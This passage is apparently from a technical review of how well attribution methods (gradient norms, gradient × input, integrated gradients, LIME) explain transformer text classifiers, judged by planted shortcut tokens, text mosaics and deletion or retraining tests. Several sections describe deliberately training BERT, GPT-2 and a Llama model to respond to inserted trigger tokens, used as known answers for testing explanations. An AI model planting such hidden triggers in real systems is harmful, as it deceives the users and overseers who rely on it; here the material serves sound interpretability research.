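- The dot product is Σgⱼeⱼ, which is gradient × input.

Suppose vectors had only four numbers, and three tokens all had the embedding (1, 0, 1, 0):

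| Token | Derivatives | L1 | L2 | Mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, −0.6, 0.3, −0.3 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | −0.6, 0.6, −0.3, 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.9 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The output is much more sensitive to A and B than to C, yet the mean ranks C first because the positive and negative derivatives within each of A and B cancel. Both norms rank A and B above C. But they give A and B the same score, although their derivatives are exact opposites, so a norm doesn't show whether a token counts for or against the class. The dot product distinguishes A from B, but its terms can also cancel. With an embedding of (1, 1, 0, 0), A would score 0.

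In BERT, the mean cancels for every word embedding. Layer normalization subtracts each vector's mean, so adding the same constant to all 768 numbers has no effect on the output. The 768 derivatives must therefore add up to zero, as the three derivatives in the layer normalization example did. Any nonzero mean that software returns at this point is rounding error. (After the first layer normalization, the derivatives no longer have to cancel.)

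Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score of all the tokens from the gradient's L2 norm and the lowest from gradient × input. A developer who suspected that the classifier favoured certain names would not know what to conclude from these scores.

For integrated gradients (IG), Bastings and colleagues summed the scores within each token's vector. Others take a norm instead. For example, *DBR* (2025), a training method meant to make language models rely less on shortcuts, identifies suspicious tokens by the L2 norm of their IG vectors.

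### How to plant a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut, built from tokens that they added to the vocabulary:

- **Single token:** the token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first determines the label.

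Their blog post on the study gives an example of an ordered pair with the made-up words "zeroa" and "onea". The text "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0, for negative, but without "onea" it would keep its original positive label.

To plant a shortcut, they copied random examples from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set each label to match the shortcut. The copies made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the model couldn't treat any text with a strange token as a special case.

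They then trained one model on this mixed data and another on the original data, and tested both on new texts that all contained the shortcut. BERT models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of these right, so they had learned the shortcut. Models trained on the original data got 50% right, so the texts contained no other clue to the label. Learning the shortcut lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points, from about 93%.

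Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label, because the model could otherwise still use the other words when they agreed with the shortcut. They got very similar results.

They planted each shortcut in three datasets: SST-2; IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long as SST-2's; and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. They compared BERT with an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

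The main measure, precision, is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top, meaning first place if there is one planted token and the top two places if there are two. If only one of two planted tokens is in the top two, precision is 0.5. A second measure, the mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the planted tokens.

### BERT and the LSTM favour different methods

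Each cell gives the precision for a single token, a token in context and an ordered pair. LIME used 3,000 copies of each text with random words replaced by the unknown token.

| Model and method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.44 |
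| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |

For BERT, the L2 norm scored 0.99 or more on seven of the nine sets, and the L1 norm did equally well. Gradient × input never got above 0.59, possibly because of the cancellation that layer normalization causes. For the LSTM, the order was nearly reversed, with gradient × input ahead on seven sets, tied on one and behind on one.

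The L2 norm scored about 0.5 on the LSTM, which suggests that it usually found one of the two tokens and missed the other. On IMDB, finding both tokens of an ordered pair meant going an average of 50 places down the list for the LSTM, but only 2 for BERT, the best possible result for a pair.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. That would fit Balduzzi and colleagues' theory of shattered gradients, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of skip connections from the effects of the many other differences between the two models.

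The results for the mean look like rounding error. The planted token has the largest derivatives, so it would also tend to have the largest rounding error, with a roughly random sign, which would put it at the very top or very bottom of the list. Consistent with this, the mean's precision was about 0.4, and on IMDB a single planted token had a mean rank of 132, roughly halfway down.

Gradient × input was also at a disadvantage because its scores can be negative. Bastings and colleagues ranked scores from most positive to most negative, so a planted token with a large negative score came last. On IMDB with a token in context, gradient × input had a mean rank of 214 for BERT, while a random order gave 161 on the LSTM's version of the data. Gradient × input must therefore often have put at least one planted token near the bottom. None of the configurations they report ranked signed scores by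 absolute value, which might have narrowed the gap. A developer looking at a heatmap could also well notice a strongly negative word.

### Integrated gradients by baseline, output and steps

The results for integrated gradients on BERT depended heavily on the settings. The cells are in the same order as before, and the mask results are for 1,000 steps.

| Baseline and output | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity | Average |
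|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector, either output | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Padding, logit | 0.79, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.28, 0.47, 0.27 | 0.36, 0.46, 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Mask, logit | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.64, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Mask, probability | 0.48, 0.48, 0.56 | 0.80, 0.47, 0.48 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.46 |

For integrated gradients, a mask baseline worked better on average than a padding baseline, and Enguehard later found the same with deletion tests. With the mask baseline, attributing the logit worked much better than attributing the probability. For gradient norms and gradient × input, the choice between logit and probability made no difference, because the sigmoid multiplies every derivative by the same factor.

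Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 changed little, except for the token-in-context shortcut with masks and probabilities, where precision rose from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST-2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB.

The row for the zero vector is identical to the row for gradient × input in the previous table, whatever the output or the number of steps. Bastings and colleagues conclude that extra steps from a zero vector make no difference. Layer normalization would explain this if they shrank the sum of the word, position and segment embeddings. The normalization would undo the shrinking, so the gradient at αx would be the gradient at x divided by α along nearly the whole path. Every step would then add a multiple of gradient × input, and the ranking couldn't change. If so, this row reflects a bad choice of baseline for BERT and is weak evidence about integrated gradients in general. In the LSTM, integrated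 gradients of the logits with a zero baseline had a precision of 0.67 to 1.00.

Even the best version of integrated gradients did worse on BERT than LIME, which averaged 0.83. LIME also depended on its settings, and its precision for a token in context on SST-2 fell from 0.88 to 0.62 when words were replaced with masks instead of unknown tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning trains the unknown token but not the mask. They didn't try the unknown token as a baseline for integrated gradients on BERT, so they may have missed a better setting.

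### How far the result reaches

Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens could determine BERT's label. Their evidence is strong but narrow, because all the results come from a single checkpoint and a single run. Chance is unlikely to explain the wide, consistent gap between the L2 norm and gradient × input, but it might explain some of the smaller differences between settings.

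The experiment also covers only English texts, two-way classification and shortcuts made of one or two particular tokens. A model might instead rely on syntax or on how many words two sentences share, which a list of token scores may not reveal.

BERT never saw the artificial tokens in pretraining, so their embeddings may be unusual. If those embeddings are short vectors, layer normalization inflates their derivatives, and ranking tokens by the L2 norm could place these tokens high partly for that reason. One could check this by testing whether the same tokens rank much lower in a model that hasn't learned to use them.

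The test also doesn't measure false alarms. Some token always ranks first, even in a model with no shortcut, and developers can't tell from precision on planted tokens when to ignore the top-ranked token.

### Text mosaics

Another test with a known correct answer favours integrated gradients. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) joins two or four texts from different classes into a "mosaic". If a positive and a negative review are joined and the positive class is being explained, positive scores should fall on the positive review and negative scores on the other. The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that has the correct sign, adjusted for the length of each text. If the words of the positive review score 0.6 and −0.1 and those of the negative review score 0.1 and −0.2, then 0.8 out of 1.0 is correct. Random attributions would score about 0.5.

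They tested fine-tuned DistilBERT models on SST-2, IMDB and Emotion, a set of tweets labelled with six emotions:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, unknown-token baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient × input | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Gradient (mean) | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

For integrated gradients, they increased the number of steps until the completeness error was below 1%. When they replaced the trained SST-2 model with a random one, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so the high score depends on what the model has learned.

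This doesn't contradict the planted-shortcut result, because the mosaics test whether a method gets the direction of a token's influence right, while the planted shortcuts test whether it finds the decisive tokens. Mariotti and colleagues reduced the gradient to its mean because they needed signed scores. DistilBERT also normalizes its summed embeddings, so the mean may again have been mostly rounding error. An L2 norm couldn't pass the mosaic test because its scores are all positive.

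The correct explanation is also less certain for mosaics than for planted shortcuts. Mariotti and colleagues used only texts that the model classified correctly, but a positive review can still contain criticism, and a method that correctly gives the critical words a negative score loses points.

### Gendered words

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. For example, the male version of "She touches the heart of her Aunt" uses "he", "his" and "Uncle". They then measured how much of each method's attribution fell on the altered words. Integrated gradients again beat the other attribution methods, on every version of BERT, but a simple covariance between words and labels, which did not use the model, did better still.

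Wilming and colleagues define the correct explanation by the data rather than by what the model uses. If BERT relies on a learned association between "kitchen" and women, a faithful method should highlight "kitchen", but their test would count that as an error.

Measuring the planted token's share of the total can also give norms a low score even when they rank that token first. Suppose the planted token has a norm of 5 and each of 20 other tokens has a norm of 1. Ranking by norm gives a precision of 1, but the planted token has only 20% of the total.

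### Realistic shortcuts and larger models

Real shortcuts are rarely as reliable as #0 and #1. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews and trained GPT-2, an older left-to-right language model, to classify the reviews. With names planted in only 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by 33 points on average when a review contained the actor associated with the opposite label. The model clearly used the names, but it still used the rest of the review.

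Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the absolute scores for a planted name and a random name in the same review. This is a useful control because a method that gives high scores to any name fails it. Integrated gradients separated the two kinds of name less well than LIME or the team's own method, which traces the output of particular attention heads back to tokens.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, moved to a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. They trained it to give a fixed one-token response whenever the prompt contained a trigger word, and scored each method by how much of its attribution fell on that word:

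| Method | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Deleting each feature in turn | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.040 |

Deletion has an advantage here because removing the trigger is the one change that stops the fixed response. No method scored above 0.08 on another version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably. Lee and colleagues suggest that the straight path between tokens harms integrated gradients, but they used only blank text as the baseline, so the baseline could also be the cause.

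Neither study tested the gradient's L2 norm on text, so neither shows whether its success with BERT carries over to larger models. The more recent *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes gradient × input in a comparison on six language models, but it evaluates the methods by deletion and similar measures instead of against planted answers.

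## Deletion and retraining tests on transformer classifiers

Planted shortcuts give researchers a known answer only for artificial tokens. To test explanations of ordinary texts, researchers usually remove the highest-scoring tokens and see how much the prediction changes. They disagree about which method does best, partly because small choices in test design can reverse the ranking of methods.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

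DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let r be the tokens that an explanation selects and m the model's probability for the class it predicted from the full text x:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected tokens takes away the evidence for the prediction, and low sufficiency, because the model makes nearly the same prediction from those tokens alone.

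Suppose a classifier gives "The plot was unwatchable" a probability of 0.95 of being negative, and the explanation selects "unwatchable". If deleting that word lowers the probability to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.40. If keeping only that word gives 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05. Both results are good, because higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

The two measures can also conflict. Suppose a review contains "dull" and "unwatchable", and either word alone is enough for a probability of 0.94. An explanation that selects only "dull" scores 0.01 on both measures, which is very good for sufficiency but very poor for comprehensiveness.

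Both numbers depend on how many tokens the explanation may select, so researchers often average over several cut-offs, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes. DeYoung and colleagues didn't claim that their measures were the best possible, and they called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

### An early result in favour of gradients

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared methods on BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The models did three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and judging the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. The comparison covered five properties:

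- **Human agreement:** whether the scores pick out the words that annotators marked.
- **Confidence indication:** how well the scores predict the model's confidence.
- **Faithfulness:** how fast performance falls as masks replace the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of tokens.
- **Rationale consistency:** whether two models with similar internal activations for a text also get similar explanations.
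- **Dataset consistency:** whether two texts that produce similar activations in one model get similar explanations.

When Atanasova and colleagues averaged the five scores, a gradient-based method came first or second in all nine combinations of model and task. But that average includes plausibility as well as faithfulness. The next table shows faithfulness alone for BERT, measured as the area under the performance curve (lower is better).

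| Score | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient, mean | 38.0 | 49.3 | 39.2 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |

Gradient × input was either the best method on two tasks or about as bad as random, depending on how the 768 products for each token were combined into one score. Their mean is the dot product divided by 768, so positive and negative products can cancel, just as they can in the dot product. The L2 norm of the products avoids this problem.

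The mean and the L2 norm did equally well for the plain gradient, which is odd because layer normalization forces the signed mean to zero at BERT's word embeddings. The software probably took absolute values before averaging, as the saliency function in the Captum library does by default, which would make the "mean" an L1 norm.

On film reviews, no method in the table clearly beat random scores. The test used only 199 reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, more than BERT can process at once. Occlusion may have done badly because it replaced tokens with a value of zero, while the test replaced them with masks. The comparison didn't include integrated gradients.

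### Texts with holes

The main objection to deletion tests is that the probability may fall because the altered text is unlike the model's training data, rather than because the deleted tokens supported the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection about altered images. BERT's pretraining hides about 15% of tokens and ordinary fine-tuning hides none, but a deletion test may hide all of them.

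Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, showed that this problem affects RoBERTa. They masked every token, leaving only the text's length as information. A model should then predict the most common class, but models with ordinary fine-tuning performed worse than that baseline.

Comparing the effect of deleting the selected tokens with that of deleting the same number of random tokens helps, since both texts are then missing equally many tokens. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because some deletions may disrupt a model's predictions more than others.

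A developer can exploit the unusual inputs that deletion tests create to inflate an explanation's score. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an algorithm, added to the model, that detects when a test has altered the input and then changes the model's output. On a dataset of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness score of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

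### Retraining after each deletion

One remedy is to train a new model on the altered texts, so that it learns to classify texts with missing words. Hooker and colleagues used this remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) on images, and trained five networks for every explanation method and level of removal. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the removed features carried useful information. If it doesn't, the explanation may be bad, or the remaining features may carry the same information as the removed ones.

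Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A faithful explanation might select only "great". Once a mask replaces it, the retrained model can use "liked" and remain just as accurate. Their recursive version of the test deals with this by computing new scores after each round:

1. Fine-tune a model and score the tokens in every text.
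2. Mask the top 10%.
3. Fine-tune a new model on the masked texts and use it to score the remaining tokens.
4. Mask another 10%, and repeat until nothing is left.

A check on artificial data used 16 features, four of which contained the same useful information. The recursive test removed features in an ideal order, while the original test did worse.

The summary score for each curve is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, divided by the largest area possible. Suppose that at one level of masking, accuracy is 85% with random masks, 70% with the method's masks and 35% with everything masked. That level contributes 15 points out of a possible 50. A score of 0% means the method did no better than random, and 100% means accuracy fell immediately to its level with everything masked.

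The results for RoBERTa varied by dataset. The bAbI tasks are questions about short artificial stories, and the anemia and diabetes tasks use hospital records.

| Dataset | Gradient (L2 norm) | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| SST | 26.1% | 18.6% | 32.9% |
| SNLI | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| Anemia | 18.2% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Diabetes | 57.9% | 53.4% | 26.1% |
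| bAbI-1 | 64.2% | 52.1% | 48.2% |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8% | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

The plain gradient beat gradient × input on all eight datasets. IG led on the two sets of film reviews and on SNLI, and the plain gradient led on the other five, though the margins of error for the hospital records and bAbI-3 were wide. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that IG, which took about 50 times as much computation, is rarely worth it. That conclusion seems too harsh for the film reviews and SNLI, where IG led by 6 to 10 points.

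The L2 norm score in these tests uses derivatives with respect to a token's one-hot vector, which has one entry per word in the vocabulary. If g is the gradient with respect to the token's embedding and e_v is the embedding of word v, the score is √(Σ_v (e_v · g)²) instead of the usual √(Σⱼ gⱼ²). The gradient × input score is the ordinary dot product of g and the token's embedding, and IG uses a zero vector as the baseline.

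One problem with retraining is that it tests a new model, so the result describes a type of model on a task rather than the classifier that needed explaining. The masks can also leak the correct label. If a method explains the correct class and therefore masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any remaining "bad" indicates a positive review, and accuracy can rise. This happened on bAbI-3, so IG's negative result there may be partly an artefact. Madsen and colleagues note that this leak can only make a method look worse than it is.

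In images, the retraining test also seems to favour blurry heatmaps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed using IG, and that smoothing another method's heatmaps improved that method's results. A retrained network can probably fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing region. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that IG did poorly on this test despite satisfying axioms such as completeness. Words are harder to guess from their neighbours than pixels are, so these results are weak evidence about text.

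### Training the model to accept masks

The other remedy is to train the original model on masked texts too. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar fine-tuned RoBERTa with half of the texts in each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they chose a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of its tokens at random. This didn't lower accuracy on 16 datasets, though training took up to about twice as long and sometimes failed on two of the artificial ones.

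Masks chosen by an attribution method differ from random masks, so the researchers also compared the model's internal activations on inputs masked each way. A statistical test found no general sign that the chosen masks produced inputs unfamiliar to the model. The same model can then be used to make the prediction, compute the attribution scores and run the deletion test.

The next table uses the same percentage as before. Madsen and colleagues tested both signed and absolute scores for gradient × input, IG and masking one token at a time. Signed scores rank evidence for the correct class first.

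| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 40% | 96% |
| Gradient × input, signed | −12% | 66% |
| Gradient × input, absolute | 24% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 106% | 136% |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45% | 98% |
| Masking each token alone, signed | 171% | 136% |
| Masking each token alone, absolute | 55% | 96% |
| Search for the most damaging order | 187% | 139% |

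Results above 100% are possible because signed scores can leave the evidence for the wrong class in place, which pushes accuracy below what the model gets with everything masked. On SST-2, keeping the signs more than doubled the result for IG. Without signs, IG and the plain gradient differed by only 5 points.

Masking tokens one at a time did well partly because the test also masks tokens. The search optimizes the test score directly, so its high score isn't independent evidence. Still, if the model handles masks properly, a user who wants to know which words' removal would hurt the prediction can find out by masking them, without using gradients.

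Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, moved the masking from fine-tuning to pretraining. They trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to restore hidden tokens, with the share of hidden tokens ranging from none to all, so masked text is a normal input for it. They score each token by occlusion, measuring how much the output's logit changes when a mask replaces the token. They argue that a gradient can approximate this change only if the model is roughly linear over the whole replacement, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

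This answers the objection for models trained this way, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model. Masking tokens one at a time still misses their joint effects, though a user of a model trained this way can mask any combination of tokens without giving it an unfamiliar input.

### Random tokens as a yardstick for seven language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model alone and change the comparison. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, alter the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

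retention = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

Here s is the model's score for its prediction. This measure is a form of sufficiency, except that higher is better. The win rate compares the explanation with 50 random sets of equally many tokens. It is the share of these sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance.

In one example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 and an empty text at 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79%, and the win rate is 92%. If random words from other texts fill the gaps instead, the score falls to 0.61, retention to 39% and the win rate to 68%.

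Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models, from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, news topics and e-SNLI. They deleted the other tokens in 56 settings, one for each combination of model, dataset and score type (attention or gradient). The win rate was below 50% in 18 settings, including 14 of the 28 that used gradient scores.

About half of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, and the reported margins of error for less extreme win rates are around 5 points, so some of these results may be due to chance. The clearest failure was the gradient score for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, which had a win rate of 29.5%. Gradient scores also had the highest win rate, 97.2% for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI.

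They say the failing gradient scores were mostly high for function words at the start of a sentence and low for the words that mattered. Their evidence is four film reviews explained with Llama 3.1. In three, the gradient selected "a" instead of adjectives such as "gorgeous", and in the fourth it selected "uses". All four had a win rate of 0%, while the average for that model and dataset was 46%, so they illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is.

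Basu and Chakraborty don't specify whether their gradient score was an L2 norm or a mean, or whether they multiplied the gradient by the embedding. In the BERT comparison, the choice between L2 norm and mean determined whether gradient × input ranked near the top or did about as well as random scores, so Basu and Chakraborty's results don't show which gradient method failed.

The results also do not apply to integrated gradients (IG), which was left out for models of 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory, and was reported only for BERT. On BERT, IG ranked second of four methods on SST-2, with a sufficiency score of 0.49 against 0.39 for the gradient. It ranked last on IMDB, with 0.15 against 0.52 for the gradient.

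IG did not significantly beat random tokens for any single text in the five datasets, but this is weaker evidence against IG than it may seem. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so after correction for testing 500 texts, no text can count as significant unless about 50 reach that value.

The comparison with random tokens is still valuable, because raw scores can be high even when the selection is no better than random. In a related experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed selected steps from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's written reasoning about film reviews. Comprehensiveness was 0.86 because removing almost any steps damaged the output, and the selected steps scored higher than only 20% of random sets.

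### Why the rankings differ

Most comparisons differ in several ways at once, but each case below changes only one thing, and the ranking of the methods changes every time.

| What changes | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SNLI, recursive retraining | On an LSTM, the gradient beats IG, 18.7% to −13.9%. On RoBERTa, IG beats the gradient, 56.7% to 50.7%. |
| Task | RoBERTa, recursive retraining | IG beats the gradient on IMDB, 35.1% to 25.4%, and loses on bAbI-1, 48.2% to 64.2%. |
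| Token score | BERT, e-SNLI, masking | Gradient × input beats LIME with an L2 norm, 37.1 to 48.1, and loses with a mean, 57.0 to 48.1 (lower is better). |
| Way of removing tokens | Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, win rate | Attention beats the gradient with deletion, 86.4% to 83.7%, and loses when other words fill the gaps, 42.6% to 83.4%. |
| Measure | BERT, e-SNLI | The gradient beats LIME in the masking test, 38.0 to 48.1, but LIME predicts the model's confidence better, with an error of 0.068 against 0.078. |

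On short texts, deleting tokens usually gave somewhat higher win rates than replacing them with other words. For most models on IMDB, replacement gave higher win rates, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves unnatural text. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both methods and treating the gap between them as uncertainty.

The wording of the prompt can affect the results. In tests on GPT-2, the gradient's win rates were 15%, 24% and 69% with three different wordings of the e-SNLI question. The choice of baseline can also affect results for integrated gradients (IG). Changing it from padding to mask tokens put ordinary IG ahead of Discretized IG.

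These differences explain some apparent contradictions. Atanasova and colleagues found that gradients did best and occlusion did badly, while Madsen, Reddy and Chandar found the opposite. Both results can be correct because the setups differed. The first comparison used a BERT model without mask training and an occlusion method that inserted zeros. The second used a RoBERTa model that had learned to handle masks, and it used masks for both the occlusion and the test.

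### From BERT to larger models

No method has performed best in every case on larger models either. Gradient × input with a dot product did poorly in deletion tests on BERT and RoBERTa, and again on Llama models with 1 and 7 billion parameters in the work on modified attention rules.

The L2 norm's success is less certain. It did well on two of three tasks in the BERT masking test, beat gradient × input on RoBERTa, and found planted shortcuts in BERT almost every time. The ICE results don't show whether this holds for larger models, because the gradient score used there may not have been an L2 norm.

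Integrated gradients (IG) beat the plain gradient on film reviews in tests with RoBERTa. On Llama 2, where IG was compared with other methods, it beat gradient × input but not the constant-weights method.

The tests also don't transfer easily between types of model. BERT and RoBERTa have a mask token, but most left-to-right language models don't. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced tokens in GPT-2 with unknown or padding tokens instead of deleting them, the win rate fell from 60% to 13% for attention and from 53% to 22% for the gradient. They attribute this to degenerate outputs. In a masking test designed for BERT, the replacement token alone can therefore make an explanation of a left-to-right model look far worse than random.
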